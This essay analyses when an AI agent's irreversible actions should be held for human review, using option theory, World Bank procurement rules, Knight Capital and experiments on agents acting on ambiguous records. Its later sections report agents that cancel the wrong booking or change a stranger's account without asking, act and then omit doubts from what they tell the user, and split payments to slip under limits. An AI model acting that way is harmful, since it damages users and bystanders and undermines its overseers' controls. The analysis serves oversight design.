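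Checking what a storage volume contains may settle within minutes whether it is safe to delete. Once someone has confirmed that it contains only test data, there may be nothing more to wait for, and the agent can delete it even if the benefit is small. In McDonald and Siegel's model, by contrast, new information never stops arriving, so the firm needs a large margin of value over cost to justify giving up the chance to learn more.

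The model fits better when an agent proposes a long-term investment whose value depends on the market, such as a ten-year lease on a warehouse. Even then, the principal has to estimate the volatility, and the threshold depends heavily on that estimate.

### Learning before acting and learning by acting

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible step. In *independent learning*, the information does not depend on taking the step. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. In *dependent learning*, someone has to take at least part of the step to find out. An oil company may have to drill a well to discover whether there is enough oil to sell.

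Quasi-option value strengthens the case for waiting when learning is independent, meaning that information arrives whether or not the decision maker acts. When learning depends on acting, the decision maker learns nothing by waiting, so the prospect of learning is a reason to do at least some of the work now.

Fisher and Hanemann wrote about land, so applying their distinction between independent and dependent learning to AI agents is an inference. Reviewing a step beforehand provides independent learning, because a reviewer can read a contract before the agent signs it, or check which system uses a storage volume before the agent deletes it. Judging by results relies on dependent learning, because there is no result until the agent has acted. A principal who could have a step checked first but looks only at its results misses whatever the check would have revealed before the agent acted.

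Independent learning usually takes time, money or effort, and Fisher and Hanemann note that it isn't worthwhile if these outweigh the improvement in the decision. Some things can be learned only by acting. A reviewer can confirm that an email states the correct price, but may have no idea whether customers will like the offer until the agent sends it to someone.

How much the agent should do depends on how quickly the information comes in. Suppose an email contains a confusing sentence, and each reader independently has a 10% chance of complaining about it. If the agent sends 20 emails, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 40 emails it is 98.5%. The principal learns a lot from the first 20 emails and little from the next 20, so a small trial is enough.

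A trial works only if a small version of the step does a small amount of harm. An agent can test an offer on a few customers, but it can't tell a journalist a small part of a secret and be sure he won't guess the rest.

### A contract with a possible fault

Suppose an agent proposes a contract that gains the principal 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1, because a clause may be unfavourable. If the agent signs at once, the contract is worth on average

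0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

A perfect review would show whether the clause is unfavourable, and the agent would sign only if it isn't. The contract would then be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is 50 more than without the review. The review is therefore worth 50 before subtracting its cost.

Now suppose the principal will always discover a bad contract before it does any harm, and can leave it at a cost of 20. Signing at once is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, so the review is worth only 2. A bad contract is as likely as before, but it now costs 20 instead of 500.

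If somebody notices the problem early in only half the cases, a bad contract costs 260 on average, halfway between 20 and 500.

| Way out of a bad contract | Sign at once | Sign after a perfect review | What the review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Leave for 20, but notice in time only half the time | 64 | 90 | 26 |
| Leave for 20, always in time | 88 | 90 | 2 |

A larger possible loss makes the review more valuable, but only up to a point. If the bad contract would lose 1,500, signing at once would be worth −60, so a principal without a review should refuse. The review is then worth 90, because it lets the principal accept the contract when it is good. It would still be worth 90 if the possible loss were a million, since the principal could always refuse. This assumes that the principal would refuse. If the agent would otherwise sign without asking, the review is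 worth the whole loss it prevents.

Learning by acting can do almost as well as a review when the agent is going to sign many similar contracts. Suppose there are ten, and either all of them contain the bad clause or none do. Signing all ten at once is worth 400. If the agent signs one, waits for the result and signs the other nine only if the first turns out well, the plan is worth

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 850.

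A perfect review before the first signature would raise this to 900. The trial provides most of the benefit because the principal uses its result for the other nine contracts. But the result comes too late for the first contract, so the review is still worth 50, as it would be for a single contract.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

So far the principal could always sign later, but the seller might find another customer during the review. If that happens with probability *s*, waiting for a perfect review is worth 90 × (1 − *s*). If the principal can't get out of a bad contract, waiting is better than signing at once as long as *s* is below 56%. If the principal can always leave the contract for 20, signing at once is better once *s* is slightly over 2%. A cancellation right is therefore especially useful when an offer may not last.

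McDonald and Siegel include this possibility by letting the project's value suddenly fall to zero, for instance because a competitor brings out something better. This affects the threshold in the same way as raising the interest rate. In one of their cases, where the interest rate is 2%, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Adding a 3% yearly chance that the opportunity disappears lowers the threshold to 1.56 times the cost.

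Sometimes waiting does the harm, and acting keeps the principal's options open. Suppose an agent finds customers' addresses on a public page and proposes taking the page down. If an average of six readers an hour arrive at random, there is a 63% chance that someone will read the page during a ten-minute review. The principal can put the page back if the agent was wrong, so the agent should take it down first and let someone review it afterwards.

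Often, acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. Governments that delay action on climate change can avoid spending on equipment that may prove unnecessary, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. The OECD points out that anyone arguing for waiting has to count both effects. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this conflict for pollution that builds up over time. The prospect of learning more can be a reason to pollute less now, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

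When an agent detects a possible break-in, both acting at once and waiting for a reviewer can do harm that can't be undone. If it disconnects a shop's server, the shop loses sales that it may never get back. If it waits, an intruder may copy more customer records. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle the choice, and the principal has to compare the expected losses from a few minutes offline with those from a few minutes of waiting.

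### Where the theory does not hold

Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for cases where the prospect of learning more makes it better to commit less now. The effect does not hold in every model, even when waiting does no permanent harm. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a sufficient condition for determining whether it does. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, found that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise but fails when the decision maker has a low "elasticity of intertemporal substitution", meaning an unwillingness to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

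A large company deciding about one contract can probably ignore this exception, since a delay of a few days hardly changes its income. The exception may matter more to a small company that needs the contract's first payment to cover this month's wages. Money that arrives next month can't pay those wages, and an average over both periods leaves that out.

The simple proof of the effect also assumes that the owner must develop all of the land or none of it. Fisher and Hanemann prove that learning never makes full development now more attractive in that case, but they don't prove it for every model. Hanemann finds that some of the conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop any share of the land. Signing a contract is usually a yes-or-no choice, but an agent may be able to choose how many customers to email or how much stock to buy. The principal then also has to compare different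 amounts, since the best first step may be to do only part of the action now.

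## Deciding which steps must be reviewed first

A perfect review of the contract with the doubtful clause was worth 50, before subtracting its cost. Real reviewers take time, miss some bad contracts and block some good ones. A principal can allow for these faults when working out how large a possible loss has to be before a review is worth paying for.

### The review threshold

Suppose an agent often takes one kind of step, such as paying a new supplier's invoice. Whether to review these steps first depends on eight quantities:

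- *p*, the probability that a step is wrong;
- *L*, the loss if a wrong step goes ahead;
- *r*, the share of that loss the principal can recover once the results are known;
- *d*, the *catch rate*, or share of wrong steps that the review stops;
- *f*, the *false-stop rate*, or share of good steps that the review blocks;
- *G*, the value of a good step;
- *c*, the cost of the review itself;
- *w*, the cost of the delay.

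A wrong step costs the principal (1 − *r*) × *L*, the part of the loss it never gets back. The review prevents this only if the step is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. The principal pays *c* + *w* for every review, including reviews of good steps. With probability (1 − *p*) × *f*, the reviewer also blocks a good step and the principal loses *G*. On average, prior review therefore pays if

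*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

As an invented example, suppose one step in a hundred is wrong, the review catches 70% of wrong steps, and the principal can recover nothing. The review costs 30 and the delay costs 20. The reviewer also blocks 5% of good steps, each worth 200. The right-hand side is then 30 + 20 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 200 = 59.9, and the left-hand side is 0.007 × *L*. Review is worthwhile if the possible loss, *L*, is above about 8,560.

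| Illustrative case | Review pays above a loss of about |
|---|---|
| The figures just given | 8,560 |
| The principal can recover 90% of the loss | 85,600 |
| The review catches only 35% of wrong steps | 17,100 |
| One step in a thousand is wrong | 85,700 |
| One step in ten is wrong | 840 |

If the principal can recover 90% of a loss by checking the results afterwards, the threshold is ten times higher. But *r* has to allow for the chance that nobody notices the loss in time. If somebody notices in only half of cases, *r* is 45% and the threshold falls to about 15,600.

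The principal will usually know least about *p*. If it knows only that between one step in a thousand and one in ten is wrong, it can let the agent issue a refund of 500 without review and should review a contract that could lose 200,000, but it can't decide most cases in between. Records of past steps and their errors would narrow the range. The catch rate is also a guess until somebody tests the reviewers.

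The formula compares acting now with reviewing now. If useful information will arrive later anyway, the quasi-option value of waiting is another reason to delay the step.

### When refusing is better than reviewing

The principal can also skip the step, which gains and loses nothing. With the first set of figures, an unreviewed step is worth 198 − 0.01 × *L* on average. A reviewed step is worth 138.1 − 0.003 × *L* on average, because the review costs money and still misses three in ten wrong steps.

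The agent should act alone if the possible loss is below 8,560, and the principal should have the step reviewed if it is between 8,560 and about 46,000. Above 46,000, even a reviewed step loses money on average, so the principal should refuse it or find a safer way to do the job. These limits assume that a good step is always worth 200. A step that could earn more would justify a larger risk.

With a catch rate of 35%, review is the best choice only for losses between 17,100 and 21,200. If the catch rate is below about 30%, review is never the best choice, however large the loss, and the principal should either let the agent act or forbid the step. A principal with a poor reviewer may therefore do better to forbid the most dangerous steps than to send them for review.

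### Classes of step

Estimating eight quantities for every step would cost more than most reviews, so a principal has to sort steps into classes and decide once for each class. If a class is too broad, its average possible loss can fall below the threshold for review even though some of its steps should be reviewed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 100 could each lose 40,000 and the rest could each lose 100. The average possible loss is 4,090, well below the threshold. Reviewing every payment would leave the principal with a net loss of about 31,000, but reviewing only the 100 with the larger possible loss would save a net 22,000 or so.

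A program can also check steps before a human does. Suppose a program checks each payment for 0.01, without noticeable delay, and has the same catch and false-stop rates as the human reviewer. If it blocks every payment it flags, review is worth its cost when the potential loss is above about 1,420. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from blocking good payments. If the program instead passes flagged payments to the human, the threshold falls to about 680, provided the program and the human make mistakes independently.

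However, the program and the human together catch only 49% of wrong payments, because the human never sees the ones the program misses. If the possible loss is above about 26,900, it's better to send every payment straight to the human.

Adding steps to a reviewer's queue can also make the other reviews worse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get too many requests click "approve" by reflex. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), reviews can get worse if reviewers are short of time.

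Suppose a reviewer checks 100 steps a week, each with a possible loss of 20,000. With the illustrative figures, these reviews save about 8,000 a week after costs. Someone then adds 400 steps with a possible loss of 9,000 each, just above the threshold for review. If the catch rate stayed at 70%, the extra reviews would save another 1,240 a week. If the heavier workload lowered it to 60%, the total saving from all 500 reviews would fall to 3,650. The principal would then have done better to leave the 400 steps unreviewed, even though each one passed the test on its own.

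### When one loss can end the business

An average gain is of little use to a company that fails before it can collect it. Suppose an agent takes 80 irreversible steps a week, each with a 0.1% chance of ruining the company. That is 4,160 steps a year. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through the year is

0.999⁴¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.6%.

A review with a 70% catch rate reduces the risk per step to 0.03%. The chance of surviving the year is then

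0.9997⁴¹⁶⁰ ≈ 29%.

The review threshold does not reflect this. Suppose ruin would cost the company its entire value of 100,000, and the other figures stay the same. Each review saves 70 on average and costs about 60, so by the formula the company should review the steps and carry on. A reviewed step is worth about 110 on average, so 4,160 of them would bring in more than 450,000 a year, but there is a 71% chance that the company will fail before it has taken them all.

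A second reviewer with the same catch rate would raise the company's chance of surviving the year to 69%, if the two reviewers' misses were independent. But reviewers who read the same misleading description are likely to miss the same mistake. To have a 95% chance of surviving, the company would need to catch 98.8% of the ruinous steps. Or it could keep the 70% catch rate and limit the agent to about 170 irreversible steps a year, or three a week.

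Errors in the steps may not be independent. If one hidden fault makes many steps wrong together, the company is more likely to have a year without any ruinous step, but a single fault the reviewer misses can affect all of those steps.

If the company needs 80 such steps a week, it should change what the agent can do. If the agent pays suppliers from a prepaid account that holds 5,000 and has no credit, a wrong payment can't lose more than 5,000. If each client's data is in a separate database with its own login key, one command can't delete everything. If no such design is possible, the agent shouldn't be able to take the step. It can prepare the work for a person to carry out, but a person who carries out 80 steps a week without checking them adds little protection.

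### Large contracts and special cases at the World Bank

The World Bank lends governments money for projects through investment project financing (IPF), and they use it to buy things like roads, computers and advice. The Bank examines some of these purchases at set stages before the borrower can go ahead, which is called prior review, and samples others afterwards. Under *Procurement in IPF and Other Operational Procurement Matters* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, prior review normally starts at the following contract values, in millions of US dollars.

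| Type of purchase | High risk | Substantial risk | Moderate risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building works | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Goods, IT and non-consulting services | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Consulting firms | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Individual consultants | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The thresholds are lower where the risk is higher, as in the review formula. For consulting firms, the high-risk threshold is an eighth of the low-risk one. All else equal, that difference would make sense if high-risk contracts were about eight times as likely to go wrong.

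Each year, Bank staff also examine at least 10% of the contracts that had no prior review. A principal could sample an agent's unreviewed steps in the same way. Sampling comes too late to prevent losses from those steps, but it helps the principal estimate *p*. If five of 500 randomly chosen steps are wrong, *p* is probably near 1%.

The World Bank used to spend much of its reviewers' time on small contracts. Devex's *World Bank procurement reform to rationalize prior review of contracts* reports that the Bank's internal audit division found that half of the Bank's prior reviews each year covered only 1% of the total value of its contracts. The Bank later concentrated prior review on high-risk or high-value contracts. Its Independent Evaluation Group wrote that this could save significant resources.

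But the value of a contract doesn't measure every kind of harm it can do. The World Bank reviews seven kinds of purchase whatever they cost. These include purchases that involve negotiations with bidders and those in which bidders submit a "best and final offer", because such arrangements are "more challenging to implement", according to the Bank's *Procurement Regulations for IPF Borrowers* (2025). Another of the seven is building works that use the Bank's standard documents and belong to projects with a high risk of sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, which the price of the works does little to indicate.

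### Categories to hold whatever the estimate

A principal should also hold some of an agent's steps for review without relying on the formula, because the estimates it uses are likely to be wrong.

The mistake that leads an agent to take a harmful step can also affect its estimate of the possible loss. The agent at PocketOS said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only test data. If someone had asked it beforehand how much could be lost, it might well have answered zero. A rule for holding steps for review should therefore depend on facts that a program can check without asking the agent, such as the type of command, the login key or the recipient's address.

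Records also help little when failures are rare, as with the shortcut that failed 2% of the time. An agent that takes 20 steps of one kind a week would need almost three years without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than one in a thousand of those steps is wrong. Its developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

A principal can easily leave other people's losses out of *L*. If a clinic's agent publishes a patient's diagnosis, the clinic may lose one customer while the patient suffers for years. A principal that counts only its own loss will review too few disclosures.

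Steps that weaken the controls look harmless if *L* includes only the immediate damage. Raising the agent's spending limit costs nothing on the day, and neither does deleting a log or giving the agent a new login key. The loss comes later, from a step that the old control would have stopped. At a minimum, a principal should therefore hold:

- any change to the agent's own permissions, limits, logs or backups;
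- any deletion of live data, unless somebody has tested how to restore it;
- any transfer of private information to a recipient who is not on an approved list;
- any access to outsiders' computer systems that they have not agreed to.

Each category should be narrow, because holding up good steps costs money too. Emergencies in which waiting does the harm also need an exception. The World Bank normally drops prior review when a borrower urgently needs help after a disaster or during a conflict. An agent could have standing permission to take down a page that exposes customers' addresses, as long as it keeps a copy and can't delete anything.

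### Hold points in nuclear construction

Builders of nuclear plants use *hold points*, where work must stop until an authorised person has inspected it and agreed that it can continue. In the United States, these are part of the quality rules in Appendix B to Part 50 of the nuclear regulations. Quality assurance is meant to provide adequate confidence that a structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service, according to the CustomsMobile website's copy of the rules, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026. Part 53, a newer set of rules for nuclear plants, still requires a quality programme that meets Appendix B during construction, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

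Unlike the World Bank's thresholds, a hold point depends on how far the work has progressed. Suppose an inspector has to check the steel bars inside a concrete wall. She can easily check them before the concrete is poured, but afterwards the builders would have to break the wall open. The best time to inspect is after all the bars are in place but before the pour.

An agent's work often has a point where one review can cover many irreversible steps. If an agent is writing to 10,000 customers, a reviewer can check the text and the list of recipients before it sends the first email. One review at a cost of 30 then covers the whole mailing, whereas reviewing each email would cost 300,000. The approval should apply only to that text and that list, because the agent could otherwise change either one and send something nobody had reviewed.

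### Limits on totals

An agent can get past a limit on single steps by splitting a large step into small ones, even if it doesn't intend to avoid the review. Suppose a payment tool rejects an invoice for 9,500 because the limit is 1,000. An agent that treats this as a technical problem may make ten payments of 950 instead.

The World Bank has several rules against this. It applies its thresholds to a whole package of purchases if the borrower offers them together. A borrower may not split up consulting work to avoid holding a competition. For contracts under prior review, the borrower also needs the Bank's agreement before making any change that would bring the total increase to more than 15% of the original price, except in cases of extreme urgency. On a contract for 1,000,000, the borrower could make three increases of 50,000 each without asking, but would need the Bank's agreement for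 a fourth.

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 from trades that were each small. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. That server still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program no longer counted the shares it had already traded for each customer, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. On 1 August 2012, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

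Reviewing each trade individually would have been impossible, and not worthwhile for an average loss of about $115. Knight needed an automatic limit on the total. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

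Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). Brokers covered by the rule must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The limits apply to totals, and the broker sets the amounts. Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year when it lost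 the money, so having a rule is clearly not enough unless the limit can stop the orders.

Knight's limits also didn't count orders it had sent that were still unfilled. Agents can create the same problem. If five agents each see that 1,000 is left in a shared budget, and each orders 900 worth of goods, they spend 4,500. The system should subtract each order from the budget before the agent sends it, and add the money back if the order fails.

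The principal also has to choose the period and the group of agents that a limit covers. A limit of 2,000 a day allows 60,000 in a 30-day month, so a monthly limit may be necessary as well. Twenty agents with separate limits of 1,000 can spend 20,000 together. Limits on totals are useful for disclosures too. An agent may have good reason to look up one customer's address, but the system should stop it from looking up 5,000 in an afternoon.

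### Three tiers for AI agents

Published advice for AI agents often sorts steps into tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends three. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, and it also takes medium-risk actions, but an operator is made aware of them. A person must explicitly approve high-risk or irreversible actions. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway outside the agent. It also recommends sending requests to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default if the first reviewer is unavailable.

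These tiers are easier to apply than the formula, but they don't give the principal a figure for where "high risk" starts. The World Bank's staff can look up a contract's value in a table, whereas two engineers using the AWS tiers might put the same payment in different tiers. The middle tier is also a form of judging by results, so it has the same weakness when the harm happens before anyone judges the result.

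The highest tier covers too many actions if the principal takes it literally. An agent can't unsend an order confirmation, so a person would have to approve every one. Suppose one confirmation in a thousand contains a mistake that costs 100. Reviewing each email would cost 50 and, with a 70% catch rate, save an average of 0.07. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same problem. Under its rule, an agent consults a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds its spending limit. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending emails and making purchases.

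*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* deals with this better by applying its rules in order. The system first blocks actions that are always forbidden, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. Confirmations that use a fixed template could go on the low-risk list, and unfamiliar actions would still go to a reviewer. But if the classes of actions are too narrow, maintaining them becomes a burden.

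None of these tiers limits totals. *Agent-Native Applications* partly addresses this by letting the program that coordinates the agents trigger a review when costs accumulate. A principal could combine these ideas by checking each step against the forbidden actions first, then the categories it always holds for review, the limits on totals, the low-risk list and finally the review threshold. The table applies that order to an imaginary small company, using the illustrative figures.

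| Proposed step | What decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the live customer database | Forbidden, because it could ruin the company | The agent's login key cannot do it |
| Send a customer list to a new address | Always-held category | A person reviews it |
| Make a fourth payment of 900 to one supplier this week | Weekly limit of 3,000 per supplier | A person reviews it together with the first three |
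| Send an order confirmation from a fixed template | Low-risk list | The agent acts alone |
| Sign a contract that could lose 12,000, with no way out | Review threshold of 8,560 | A person reviews it |
| Sign the same contract with a cancellation right that would reliably save 90% of the loss | Review threshold of 85,600 | The agent acts, and a named person checks the contract before the right expires |

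## Whether an agent stops and asks by itself

A list of steps to hold works only if something outside the agent compares each step with the list. Letting the agent recognise a dangerous step and ask before taking it would need less of the principal's time, because the principal would only have to deal with the agent's questions. The agent also has information about what it has read and where it is unsure. But the belief that makes a step wrong can also make it look too safe to ask about.

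### Learning when a mistake is permanent

Most theory about how machines learn assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows what an agent can achieve when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent faces a long series of situations while doing real work, and in each one it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. A *catastrophe* is any irreparable harm, including smaller ones such as a serious medical error.

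Let *μ*ₜ be the chance that step *t* causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product *μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T. The agent never learns what these chances are and can learn only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

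Trial and error can't achieve this. A learner is usually considered successful if its average loss per step approaches zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million is improving by that standard, but the improvement is unlikely to help a company that any one of those mistakes could destroy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an example with two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that knows nothing about them can find out which is which only by choosing one, and it can't reverse that choice.

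### What asking can guarantee

An agent that can ask for help may still ask too rarely to be safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. The agent asks too rarely to cover most sections, so it has to guess in the rest, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

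The result is much better if the mentor decides by a rule from a known family, and that family is simple enough that an agent could learn the right rule if no mistake were catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues give a method for this case. The agent keeps a set of candidate rules and trusts those that have matched the mentor's choices. It occasionally asks at random to update that trust. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The updates keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

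With this method, both regret and the share of steps with questions approach zero. Leaving out logarithmic and constant factors, the proven limits are

regret: *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), number of questions: *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)),

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, a thousand times as many steps cut the limit on regret to a tenth and the limit on the share of steps with questions to about a third. With ten features, they fall only to 72% and 85%, and the logarithmic factors slow the decline further. These are upper limits, so an agent could do better, but they offer little comfort to a principal whose agent reads long documents and uses dozens of tools.

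The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to an agent that also has to earn rewards, since an agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing useful. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path. Some earlier theories compare the two only from wherever the agent has ended up. By that measure, an agent that has chosen permanently low rewards counts as a success from then on, because the mentor could do no better from the same position.

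### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The agent is only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. In their model, the mentor also answers immediately, which a reviewer who is away can't do.

The proof also needs *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If *x* and *x*′ are two situations and *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in *x*, then for some fixed number *L*,

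|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × the distance between *x* and *x*′.

An agent that asks only when a situation looks unfamiliar can fail to ask before a harmful deletion. Two storage volumes may have similar names and sizes, while one holds test data and the other a live database. If the agent's information doesn't distinguish them, permission to delete the first looks like good evidence for deleting the second, so the agent doesn't ask.

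### When a search hides the second record

Today's agents do not run this method, so experiments are needed to find out whether they ask. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched that name. The agent had tools for searching, opening records and cancelling, and was told in the cancelling tool's description that the action was permanent. If it cancelled without asking which reservation the user meant, it could cancel a stranger's flight.

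The researchers wrote 16 such requests and ran each one five times for each combination of agent and search type. They tested 36 earlier models from many companies and, separately, three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search showed | Earlier models that acted in more than half their runs | Earlier models' runs that ended in action | Same share for each of the three newest |
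|---|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one existed | 33 of 36 | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of another | 32 of 36 | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned in the tool's description | 32 of 36 | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 29 of 35 | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 23 of 36 | 54% | 0% |
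| Both reservations | 6 of 36 | 20% | 0% |

When there was a second reservation but nothing pointed to it, even the newest models acted without asking almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing the agent can look up differs between the two cases, any agent will act without asking equally often in both. An extra instruction to be careful can make the agent ask more often, but it will then ask just as often when there is only one reservation.

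The count of two is a better test of the agents because it contradicted their assumption. Most of the earlier models could report the count when the researchers asked for it separately, but most of those models still cancelled in at least a quarter of their runs. Models rarely cancelled after opening the second reservation, but they cancelled in about three quarters of the runs in which they didn't open it. Opening the record may not have caused the caution, since each model chose whether to look. However, when the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted in almost every run when there was only one match.

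After a count of the matching records, models acted in 54% of runs without a written instruction to ask when several records fit, and in 9% with it. But with the instruction, 16 of the 36 earlier models acted in at most a quarter of runs even when there was clearly only one record. Only seven kept acting on clear requests while becoming much more cautious about ambiguous ones. Some models asked too much even without the instruction. Mistral Large 3, for example, carried out only 8% of the clear requests.

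A user who states an assumption to help an agent may also make it either more or less careful. In another set of tasks, a user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the search reported that the folder contained one item. Among 27 models that reliably acted when the folder was empty, adding the sentence "It is empty" to the request reduced how often they wrongly acted from 67% to 28%. The sentence seems to have given the models something to check. In the reservation tasks, adding "There is only one" increased how often 18 reliable models acted after a count of two, from 65% to 78%.

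### A wrong account in a shop

Zhao and colleagues then tried a longer task from tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated shop customers. They added a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person asking for help. The shop's search tool returned only the first match.

When the stranger came first, 13 earlier models changed the stranger's records or used the stranger's payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning the account. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When both customers were returned, the agents made unquestioned changes to the wrong account much less often, but they revealed the stranger's details in roughly a third of conversations.

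A different search tool avoided both kinds of harm. It required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with it, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer. The tool works only if the customer is honest and knows the street, but it doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything.

Asking did not always help. Two of the newest models made 14 changes after questioning which account was right. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not have distinguished the accounts, and none followed an answer that did. An agent therefore needs to ask a question whose answer can distinguish the possibilities, and wait for that answer before acting.

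These experiments used invented records and short prompts, so the percentages don't predict how often a particular company's agent will make such mistakes. Hidden matches may also be less common in practice. In a survey of 418 search tools, about two in five of the general-purpose tools that limited their results gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of those tools showed at least ten records, though, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear.

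### Acting first and telling the user later

If an action is reversible, an agent can reasonably act first and tell the user about its doubts while there is still time to undo it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 of the earlier models by changing the tool's description to say that the action could be undone and adding a tool for restoring the record. Models that had previously held back acted more often. In some conditions, the rate at which several models acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points.

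Acting more often would have been fine if the models had also told the user. Twelve models acted when the search counted two records, and 11 of them mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs where they acted. The user would often have had the right to undo the action without knowing there was a reason to.

Some models also told the user about the other record, but only after the cancellation. When the action was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B did this in 63% of the runs in which it had acted after a count of two.

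This is a problem for rules that let an agent take a restorable step alone and then notify someone, as Waghmare and Sufi suggest and as AWS recommends for medium risks. The tool that carries out the step should send the notification, because the agent may leave out what the user needs to know. In the reservation case, the notification should include the number of matching records.

### Training agents to leave things alone

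Researchers were trying to train agents to avoid irreversible effects before language models could use tools well. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a training penalty for actions that make it impossible to reach situations the agent could otherwise have reached. An agent that broke a vase would lose points because no later action could restore it. Such a penalty can also discourage changes the user wants, such as deleting a file, because they may be impossible to undo.

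Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) tried to have an agent learn from experience which steps it can reverse. As Plaut and colleagues describe the method, if one situation always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. Nobody has to label the steps, but the agent needs records of comparable events, and the method has no guarantee on regret.

Developers now also train agents against particular kinds of damage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. In training, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI also wrote a test of whether models preserve such edits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1,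 up from 0.76 for the previous model, but these figures come from a copy of the results published by the vendor OwnYourAI, which is weak evidence.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), placing a user's changes and data where the agent was likely to overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. OpenAI had dropped the extra instructions to be cautious that it used with earlier models, hoping to train the caution in while making the model more independent. Both models scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

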